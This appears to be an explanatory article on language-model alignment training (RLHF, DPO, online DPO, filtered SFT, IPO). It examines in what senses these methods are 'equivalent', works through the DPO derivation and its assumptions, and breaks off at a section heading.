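# When theoretically equivalent alignment training methods behave differently in practice

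## The training methods and what it means to call two of them equivalent

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers pretrain it on a large body of writing, mostly from the web, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. At that point the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name and then continues with text about executive orders, online gambling deadlines and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which went through further training called post-training, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Alignment training is the part of post-training that moves a model towards the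 behaviour people prefer.

Theorists have proved that certain pairs of alignment training methods are equivalent, but practitioners who try both methods in such a pair often get different models. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealized assumptions, training on a fixed set of responses and training on the model's own fresh samples lead to equally good models. It also lists academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which training on fresh samples works better. The tension arises partly because "equivalent" can refer to at least five different relations between two methods.

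### The language model as a policy

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that trains a system through rewards for its actions. A policy, in RL, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model fits that description. Given a prompt $x$, it produces a response $y$ one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities:

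$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\pi_\theta(y_3\mid x,y_1,y_2)\times\cdots$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ are the successive tokens of the response. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Treating the entire response as a single action is often simpler, since most preference data and rewards apply to whole responses.

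Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change a policy. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to lower a loss, here the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which makes those responses more probable. Training takes many small steps along the gradient, the direction in the space of weights in which the loss changes fastest. SFT needs someone to write the good responses, and its data doesn't mark any response as bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparisons between responses are often easier to collect.

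### Preferences, rewards and the price of moving

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. To learn from such pairs, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a scalar reward $r$ and the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

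If two responses have rewards 2 and 1, annotators prefer the better one 73% of the time. With a gap of 3 the figure is 95%, and with no gap it is 50%. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as rewards of 2 and 1, so comparisons determine the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

An explicit reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a copy of the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to lower the classification loss

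$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\phi$ the reward model's weights.

A high reward is not the whole goal. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was built from, and a policy that chases its scores too far can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore sets a price on moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which training starts:

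$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

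A toy case illustrates the trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β is 1. A policy that stays at the reference scores 0.50. One that always gives the better response earns a reward of 1 but loses 0.69 to the penalty for moving away from the reference, so it scores 0.31. The best policy gives the better response 73% of the time and scores 0.62. At β = 0.1, the best policy almost always gives the better response. The 73% is also the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response is preferred when the reward gap is 1, and the derivation of direct preference optimization uses this link between optimal policies and preference probabilities.

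### Four ways from data to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its two-stage form, begins with an SFT model. Developers sample pairs of responses from it, have people mark the better one, and fit an explicit reward model to the labels. In the RL stage, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty. An RL algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the updated policy generates new responses for the next round. Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the RL stage for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern.

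Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same kind of preference pairs but has no separate reward model and no RL stage. It trains the policy directly on the fixed pairs, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with a different score. That score, called the implicit reward, is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference policy's. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. In the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the pairs come from the reference policy, but developers often reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. If that model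 is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fitting a reference policy to the chosen responses. DPO keeps two models in memory during training, compared with four for RLHF, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed preference pairs with new ones collected during training. At each step, the current policy produces two responses to a prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on that pair. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, use a language model as the annotator because humans would be far too slow and expensive. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), other preference losses can replace DPO's in the same loop.

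Filtered SFT, also called rejection sampling or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, needs no preference pairs. Developers sample many responses from the model, keep those that pass a check (such as having a correct final answer) or that a reward model scores highly, and run ordinary SFT on them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, separate SFT from RL by the source of the responses, which are given examples in SFT and the model's own output in RL. Filtered SFT doesn't fit neatly into either category because it treats the model's own output as given examples. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) identifies two drawbacks of drawing the samples only once, from the starting model. Many samples may fail the check, and the policy can overfit the finite set that passes.

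| Method | Separate reward model? | Fresh samples during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | No | No |
| Online DPO | Not necessarily, but new pairs need a judge | Yes |
| Filtered SFT | Optional; an answer checker will do | No, unless developers run further rounds |

Real pipelines combine these methods. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained with large-scale RL, then SFT on about 800,000 examples that included filtered samples from the RL model, then more RL.

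### Five meanings of "equivalent"

Two methods may be equivalent in that they have the same loss function. Implicit and explicit reward models are equivalent in this sense, because both are trained to lower the same classification loss on the same pairs. Rafailov and colleagues add that, under mild assumptions, the implicit form can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses to that prompt. But the loss is the same only as a function of the scores. An explicit reward model computes its score in an output layer, while an implicit reward comes from the probabilities of every token in the response, so one gradient step on the same pair can change the two models' scores for other responses quite differently.

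Two methods may instead have the same optimum, meaning that they use different losses, and perhaps very different computations, but share the same best policy. The claim that DPO is equivalent to two-stage RLHF is of this type. DPO lowers a classification loss on fixed preference pairs, while RLHF raises a regularized reward on the policy's own samples, so a step of one need not resemble a step of the other. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) states that both methods reach the optimal policy, though by different routes and at different speeds, if data are unlimited, optimization is exact, the reward model class contains the true reward, and the policy class contains the optimal policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equivalence also depends on the reference policy.

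Swamy and colleagues prove that offline and online optimization also have the same optima, provided that optimization is exact and the reward model class covers the same reward functions as the policy class. If the objective includes a reference policy, the best policies must also lie inside the policy class. The theorem holds for any set of preference pairs, however small, which makes it stronger than a result that assumes unlimited data but also easier to misread.

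Two methods can also be equivalent in a more local sense, when their gradients match at one point. This is the usual basis for calling filtered SFT a form of RL. REINFORCE, the simplest RL algorithm for policies, samples a response and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by its reward. If correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0, only correct responses change the weights, each in the same way as an SFT example. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that at the policy that produced the samples, the step that lowers the filtered SFT loss points in exactly the REINFORCE direction. The SFT step is longer by a factor of one over the success rate, so for a model that succeeds a quarter of the time it is four times as long, unless the learning rate compensates. After that step, the samples no longer come from the current policy. Further steps on them move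 the model toward a fixed target, the old policy's behaviour given that it succeeded, and are no longer policy-gradient steps for the current policy.

Developers can restore the match by drawing new samples before every update. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, derives the same update direction for this online version of filtered SFT and for REINFORCE without a baseline (a reference level subtracted from the reward). *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning* shows that NFT, a supervised method that also learns from wrong answers, is equivalent to the RL algorithm GRPO when training is strictly on-policy, meaning that each update uses responses from the current policy.

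If two methods have the same gradient at every setting of the weights, then with the same start, step sizes and data they pass through the same models, so they match whenever training stops. Swamy and colleagues give the example of SPIN, which treats human demonstrations as chosen responses and the model's own samples as rejected ones. In a linear version of SPIN, the model's samples contribute zero to the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, and this leaves the SFT gradient. The equality holds only on average, since a real run draws a finite number of samples and so has noise that SFT does not. The standard equivalence claims about DPO and RLHF, about the two kinds of reward model, and about offline and online training do not extend to matching gradients at every setting of the weights.

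Finally, two methods may be called equivalent because the objective of one is a lower bound on the objective of the other. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) describe filtered SFT this way, as a lower bound on the RL objective when rewards are sparse. Raising the bound raises the guaranteed minimum value of the true objective, but the policy that maximizes the bound may not maximize the true objective.

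### What a shared optimum leaves open

An optimum is where training would end if it ran to completion. Two methods can share an optimum and still produce models that are arbitrarily far apart before they reach it. In an example from Russo, that distance is almost as large as the distance from the starting model to the optimum. A policy chooses between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and it starts by picking each equally often. The best policy always picks the better option. One exact round of filtered SFT raises the probability of picking that option from 50% to 50.5%, which closes 1% of the gap in success rate. Repeated rounds do approach the best policy, but each multiplies the odds by only about 1.02, so the policy needs about 230 rounds to pick the better option 99% of the time. After three rounds, the model is still very close to the starting one.

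The objective also affects which questions a model improves on most in a limited training run. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that REINFORCE with right-or-wrong rewards maximizes the average chance $p$ of a correct answer, while a version of filtered SFT that draws new samples at every step maximizes the average of $\log p$. For a sufficiently expressive model, both are maximized when every answer is correct. But the slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so the logarithm multiplies the update by 100 on a question the model gets right 1% of the time, and by 2 on one it gets right half the time. If training is limited to a few thousand steps, the two methods could easily produce models that are good at different questions.

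Limited data make the problem worse because the optimum on the dataset may not be the intended one. In the earlier example, the true rewards of two responses differ by 1. With many labels, about 73% favour the better response, and the classification loss is lowest when the learned gap is also 1. If the dataset instead contains the pair only once, with one label, the loss is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Unless the model class or an added penalty bounds the gap, the loss has no minimum for either an explicit reward model or DPO, so a theorem about exact minimizers does not apply. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data then determine how large the gap becomes.

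Even when the minimum is well behaved, methods can need very different amounts of data to get near it. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy and neither model class is too small, yet RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to estimate the reward well.

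## How DPO is derived from RLHF, and the premises of the proof

The proof that DPO and two-stage RLHF share an optimum takes about a page of elementary algebra. Rafailov and colleagues solve RLHF's objective exactly, rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model. This gives the DPO loss, which has no separate reward model. Several of the steps require conditions that a real training run may not meet.

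### The best policy for a given reward

Consider a single prompt, so that $x$ can stay out of the notation. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}\right]$$

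This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

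With this definition the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

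Suppose the prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\times\exp(r)$ | $\pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column sums to $Z=2.79$, and dividing by it gives the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which scores $\log Z$, or 1.03, on the objective. A policy that stays at the reference scores 0.70, and one that always gives C scores 0.39. Their shortfalls, 0.33 and 0.64, are exactly their KL divergences from $\pi^*$. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the KL penalty for moving away from the reference, and the best policy shifts to about (0.04, 0.16, 0.80).

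At this point Rafailov and colleagues let the policy be any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls this a tabular policy class, as if the model were a table with a freely adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. A real language model has far fewer weights than such a table would have entries, so it may be unable to reduce the divergence from $\pi^*$ to zero.

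### Reading the formula backwards

The formula for $\pi^*$ was not new in 2023, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work in RL. It is hard to use directly because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ responses that are 50 tokens long. Their contribution was to take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

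$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

The first term is the implicit reward of the optimal policy. The last column of the table shows its value for each of the three responses. Adding $\log Z=1.03$ to each value gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

$Z$ is still in the equation, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the two copies of $\beta\log Z$ cancel:

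$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

In the example, people choose B over A 73% of the time, C over B 73%, and C over A 88%. The reward column and the last column of the table both give these figures.

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation. It amounts to minimizing the average negative log-probability of the labels. If $s_\theta(y)$ stands for the implicit reward of the trainable policy, each preference pair contributes

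$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

which is the DPO loss.

The example also works in reverse, from labels to policy. Suppose the rewards are unknown, but there are enough labels to show the preference rates of 73%, 73% and 88%. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss on each pair is 0.693. The loss on comparisons of A with B is lowest when B's implicit reward is 1 higher than A's. This minimum is 0.582 rather than 0 because annotators prefer A 27% of the time. A gap of 1 means that B must be $(0.3/0.5)\times e=1.63$ times as probable as A. By the same reasoning, C must be $(0.2/0.5)\times e^2=2.96$ times as probable as A. Only one distribution has these ratios, and it is the $\pi^*$ in the table.

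For any pair, the optimal ratio follows from the reference ratio and the odds that people prefer the first response:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)}{P(y_2\succ y_1)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that DPO and RLHF with PPO reach the same optimum when the dataset includes the true preference probabilities, those probabilities obey the Bradley-Terry model, and the language model is "adequately expressive". The first condition is hard to meet because a dataset with one label per pair records only which response won a single comparison, which is a very noisy estimate of a probability such as 73%.

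The constant $\beta\log Z$ can be ignored because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the comparison probabilities or, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, the optimal policy. If every reward in the example were 5 points higher, each entry in the fourth column would be $e^5$ times as large, and so would $Z$, so the optimal policy would stay the same. They also prove that, among reward functions that differ only by such constants, exactly one is the implicit reward of some policy, provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. In the example, that reward function is the last column of the table.

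The constant can still affect training. Subtracting $\beta\log Z$ from the reward in the RL stage doesn't change the optimum, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that without this kind of adjustment the policy gradient can have high variance, which makes learning unstable. RLHF implementations often estimate a similar baseline with an extra network. DPO needs no baseline because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

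$Z$ also cancels in rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to these rankings. It assumes that people pick their favorite response first, with probability proportional to $\exp(r)$, then their favorite of those that remain, and so on. At each pick, the factor containing $Z$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the same derivation gives a version of DPO for rankings.

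### From labels to a policy in one step or two

The derivation so far starts from the true reward, which no developer has. In practice, RLHF fits a reward model to a finite set of labels. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that DPO and RLHF agree when they use the same dataset, if some reward function minimizes the reward model's loss. The reward model's loss for any reward $r$ equals the DPO loss for the policy that is optimal under $r$, because both give the labels the same probabilities. RLHF chooses the reward $\hat r$ with the lowest loss. If another policy had a lower DPO loss than the optimal policy for $\hat r$, that policy's implicit reward would have a lower loss than $\hat r$, which is a contradiction.

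This argument doesn't require people's preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Both methods use the Bradley-Terry loss, which is enough for them to produce the same policy, whether or not that policy is any good. But the argument does assume that the reward model can be any function and the policy any distribution.

Swamy and colleagues extend the result to restricted classes of models and describe the two methods as different sequences of projections. Projecting onto a set here means picking the member closest to some target, as measured by KL divergence. Because KL divergence is not symmetric, a projection can be forward, averaging over the data, or reverse, averaging over the model's own samples.

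DPO makes one forward projection, from the labels onto the set of policies. It picks the policy whose implied preference probabilities are closest to the observed ones. In the example, the untrained policy implies that B beats A half the time, while annotators choose B 73% of the time. The forward KL divergence for that pair is 0.111, which is the starting loss (0.693) minus the lowest achievable loss (0.582).

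RLHF makes two projections. Fitting the reward model is a forward projection from the labels onto the set of reward functions. The RL stage is a reverse projection from $\pi^*$, the optimal policy for the fitted reward, onto the set of policies that the network can represent. The RL objective is $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so raising $J$ is the same as lowering the divergence from $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ is in the policy class, the reverse projection returns it unchanged. Otherwise, it returns another policy in the class, which may differ from the one a forward projection would return.

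The first theorem leaves out the reference policy. The RL stage replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability, and β is 1. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of reward models, and $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ the set of reward functions that score a response by its log-probability under some policy in $\Pi$. Swamy and colleagues prove that if $\mathcal{R}=\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$, two-stage RLHF returns exactly the policies that maximize the likelihood of the labels directly.

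The proof follows the two projections. Because the classes match, the best-fitting reward model $\hat r$ is the log-probability of the maximum likelihood policy. The RL stage then finds the policy closest to the distribution proportional to $\exp(\hat r(y))$. Since $\hat r$ is already a log-probability, that distribution is the maximum likelihood policy itself, which belongs to $\Pi$ and is at distance zero. Swamy and colleagues summarize this as the invariance of maximum likelihood to reparameterization. Similarly, fitting a circle to a set of points gives the same circle whether one adjusts its radius or its diameter.

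The second theorem restores the reference policy and concludes that RLHF equals DPO, with the extra condition that $\Pi$ contains both the policy that maximizes the plain likelihood over all policies and the one that maximizes the DPO likelihood over all policies. This condition is needed because the reward class contains functions of the form $\log\pi$, whereas DPO scores responses with $\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a restricted class, these two sets of functions can differ, and the best fit in one need not correspond to the best fit in the other. When $\Pi$ contains both optimal policies, the restriction has no effect, and the DPO policy is the plain maximum likelihood policy multiplied by the reference policy and rescaled. In the example, the plain policy is about (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). Multiplying by (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rescaling gives (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), as before.

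Shi and colleagues show that a different definition of matching makes the extra condition unnecessary. If the reward class equals the set of functions $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for policies $\pi$ in the policy class, up to a constant for each prompt, then exact RLHF and exact DPO perform equally well even when the reward class lacks the true reward and the policy class lacks the optimal policy. Both methods fit the same reward function, and the optimal policy for that function is the DPO policy, which is in the policy class by construction. Real reward models may not match the policy class in either sense. A reward model that starts as a copy of the SFT model probably has similar capacity to the policy, but a network with a scalar output and a network that predicts tokens may still represent different sets of reward functions.

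The condition on the unrestricted optima is also harder to satisfy than it looks. If each pair in a dataset has one label and the labels never conflict, the loss has no minimum unless some response can have probability zero, as in the earlier case of a single labelled pair. A standard language model gives every response a positive probability, so the theorem's condition fails for such a dataset, however large the network is.

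Even when the theorem applies, DPO and RLHF share a set of optimal policies that may be large. Suppose annotators in the example compare only A and B. Their labels determine that B should be 1.63 times as probable as A but give no information about C, so the policies (0.304, 0.496, 0.200) and (0.038, 0.062, 0.900) have the same DPO loss. RLHF's reward model can likewise give C any score without changing its loss. A DPO run could therefore end at one of these policies and an RLHF run at the other.

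### What passing through a reward model can lose

If both methods lead to the same policy, RLHF's extra stage looks like wasted effort, and information theory seems to strengthen the case against it. The relevant result is the data processing inequality. As *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains it, someone who uses one variable to predict another can't improve the prediction by processing the first variable. In symbols, if $W$ depends on $U$ only through $V$, then

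$$I(U;W)\le I(U;V)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

In RLHF, $U$ is what people prefer, $V$ is the set of labels, and $W$ is the reward model. Suppose the reward model is too crude to distinguish B from C and gives them the same score. The labels show that people choose C over B 73% of the time, but the policy trains only on the scores, so it can't use this information. DPO trains directly on the labels and could still use it.

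Swamy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the fresh samples in the RL stage. The policy produces new responses, but a reward model trained on the old labels scores them, so this stage adds no new human judgement. They also say that, given the reward model, one could in principle compute its optimal policy without drawing any samples.

This argument assumes that the reward model and the policy share the same preference data and starting checkpoint. A reward model that starts from a stronger model or learns from additional labels adds information that the policy would not otherwise have. A person or separate language model that judges new responses during online DPO also adds such information. The inequality therefore applies more directly to controlled comparisons than to many production pipelines.

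A more basic limit is that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues. Its example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at games using only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm. Both have short descriptions, so by the usual measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that computation can increase epiplexity.

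For preference training, the labels might therefore determine the best policy without giving a limited training run any practical way to find it. Sampling from the policy can't reveal new facts about what people prefer, but it could make the facts already in the labels easier to use. The inequality doesn't settle whether it does. In the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, online training did better than offline training, even though both used the same data.

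### The premises

DPO and PPO reached different results in the original DPO experiments. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy. This held even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores, so a poor reward model can't explain the whole gap. An exact optimizer of the true reward would achieve the highest possible reward for its distance from the reference policy, at least on its training prompts, so PPO most likely stopped short of its own optimum.

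Exact optimization is one of six premises behind the claim that DPO and RLHF both reach the best policy under people's true reward. Yang and colleagues argue for a seventh, about the reference policy, though the algebra above is valid without it.

1. Bradley-Terry preferences: the proof writes the probability of each label as the sigmoid of a reward difference, which is what makes $\beta\log Z$ cancel.
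2. A policy class able to express the optimum: the proof sets $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ to zero, which requires $\pi^*$ to be in the class.
3. Matching reward and policy classes: the theorems for restricted models treat the reward model and the directly trained policy as two fits of the same loss over the same set of scores.
4. Enough data: the proof replaces true preference probabilities with observed labels, so the fitted reward gaps equal the true ones only if the labels are numerous enough.
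5. Coverage of all relevant responses: the proof recovers the whole policy from ratios between pairs, so comparisons must link every response to the others, directly or through a chain.
6. Exact optimization: the proof compares the minimum of the DPO loss with the policy that RLHF reaches by fully minimizing the reward model's loss and then fully maximizing the RL objective.

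## When preferences or the reference policy do not fit the assumptions

Real preference labels often do not yield probabilities that fit the Bradley-Terry model. Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence between DPO and RLHF also fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response.

### One label per pair

Under the optimal policy, the probability ratio of two responses equals their ratio under the reference policy times the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. If 99% of people prefer the first response, the reference ratio is multiplied by 99 at β = 1 but only by 1.6 at β = 10. A large β therefore keeps the policy near the reference policy. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider the case where 100% of people prefer the first response. The odds are then infinite, and so is the multiplier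 for every β, so the optimal policy never gives the second response.

Human preferences are rarely that certain, but a small sample can make them look certain. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labels will all agree 52% of the time, and with a single label the observed preference is always 0 or 1. Some public datasets have only one label per pair. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's dialogue data on helpfulness and harmlessness as an example, and shows that on such data the minimum of the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference policy at any β. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, whatever probability the reference policy gave that response.

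Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a policy over three responses and a dataset in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on A at every β they tried. A response that always loses ends up with a probability near zero. They expect the second case to be much more common in real data, because when a small dataset is drawn from a huge space of responses, many responses will appear only once.

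Exact RLHF would do no better, because its reward model also has no finite best fit to such labels. But Azar and colleagues observe that real reward models underfit these labels and that developers usually regularize the models, so the scores stay finite. If reward training stops when the score gap is 4, where the loss is 0.018, the RL stage multiplies the reference ratio by 55 at β = 1 and by 2.7 at β = 4, so β matters again. In their view, DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model.

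This protection comes from stopping before the loss reaches its minimum, which DPO users can do too. If a DPO run stops when the loss on the pair is 0.018, its implicit rewards also differ by 4, and the policy has the same ratio that exact RL would have produced. But RLHF makes this easier to control, because developers can regularize the reward model and check it on held-out comparisons before they choose β. In DPO, a single run determines both the fit to the labels and the distance from the reference policy.

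### IPO and its bounded reward

The underlying problem, according to Azar and colleagues, is the scale on which DPO and RLHF measure preference. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, both methods maximize the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, and near certainty they magnify small differences. A rise from 99% to 99.3% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. Identity preference optimization (IPO), their remedy, uses the plain probability of winning:

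$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here μ is the distribution that supplies the comparison responses. A response's reward is now its average win rate against μ. Since a win rate lies between 0 and 1, the KL penalty still constrains the policy even when preferences are certain.

Suppose there are two responses, the first is always preferred to the second, and μ and the reference policy both produce each response half the time. The first response has a win rate of 75%, because half of its comparisons are against itself and count as ties. The second has a win rate of 25%. IPO's best policy gives the first response 62% of the time at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO's best policy gives it 100% of the time at both values.

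IPO needs no reward model and no RL stage. Its loss on a preference pair is a squared error:

$$\left(\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where ρ is again the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the loss is lowest when the chosen response has gained on the rejected one by a factor of 148. Beyond that point the loss rises again, whereas the DPO loss on a pair with one label keeps falling. IPO is not another route to the usual RLHF optimum, though. It matches RLHF with the win rate as the reward, so a developer who switches to IPO also switches objectives, and the same β no longer means the same thing.

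Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four responses. The evidence from language models is mixed. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which trains models to reach a target number by arithmetic, found that IPO's accuracy varied less with β, while DPO needed a larger β to remain stable. DPO did better than IPO in two studies that used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a baseline model. Hu and colleagues report win rates of 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO with Llama-3-Base-8B, after correcting for answer length. Yang and colleagues report 25.1% and 20.4% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

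One likely reason is that developers seldom train DPO close to the minimum of its loss. Hu and colleagues point out that DPO models still reflect the reference policy in practice, and link this to training constraints such as early stopping and weight decay. The failure that IPO prevents may not have time to develop in a short run.

IPO also limits only the ratio between the two responses in each training pair, so the policy can still change elsewhere. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on Anthropic's dialogue data and tested them on commonsense questions and mathematics problems. Both DPO and IPO significantly reduced performance on these unrelated tasks.

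### Preferences that no scalar reward fits

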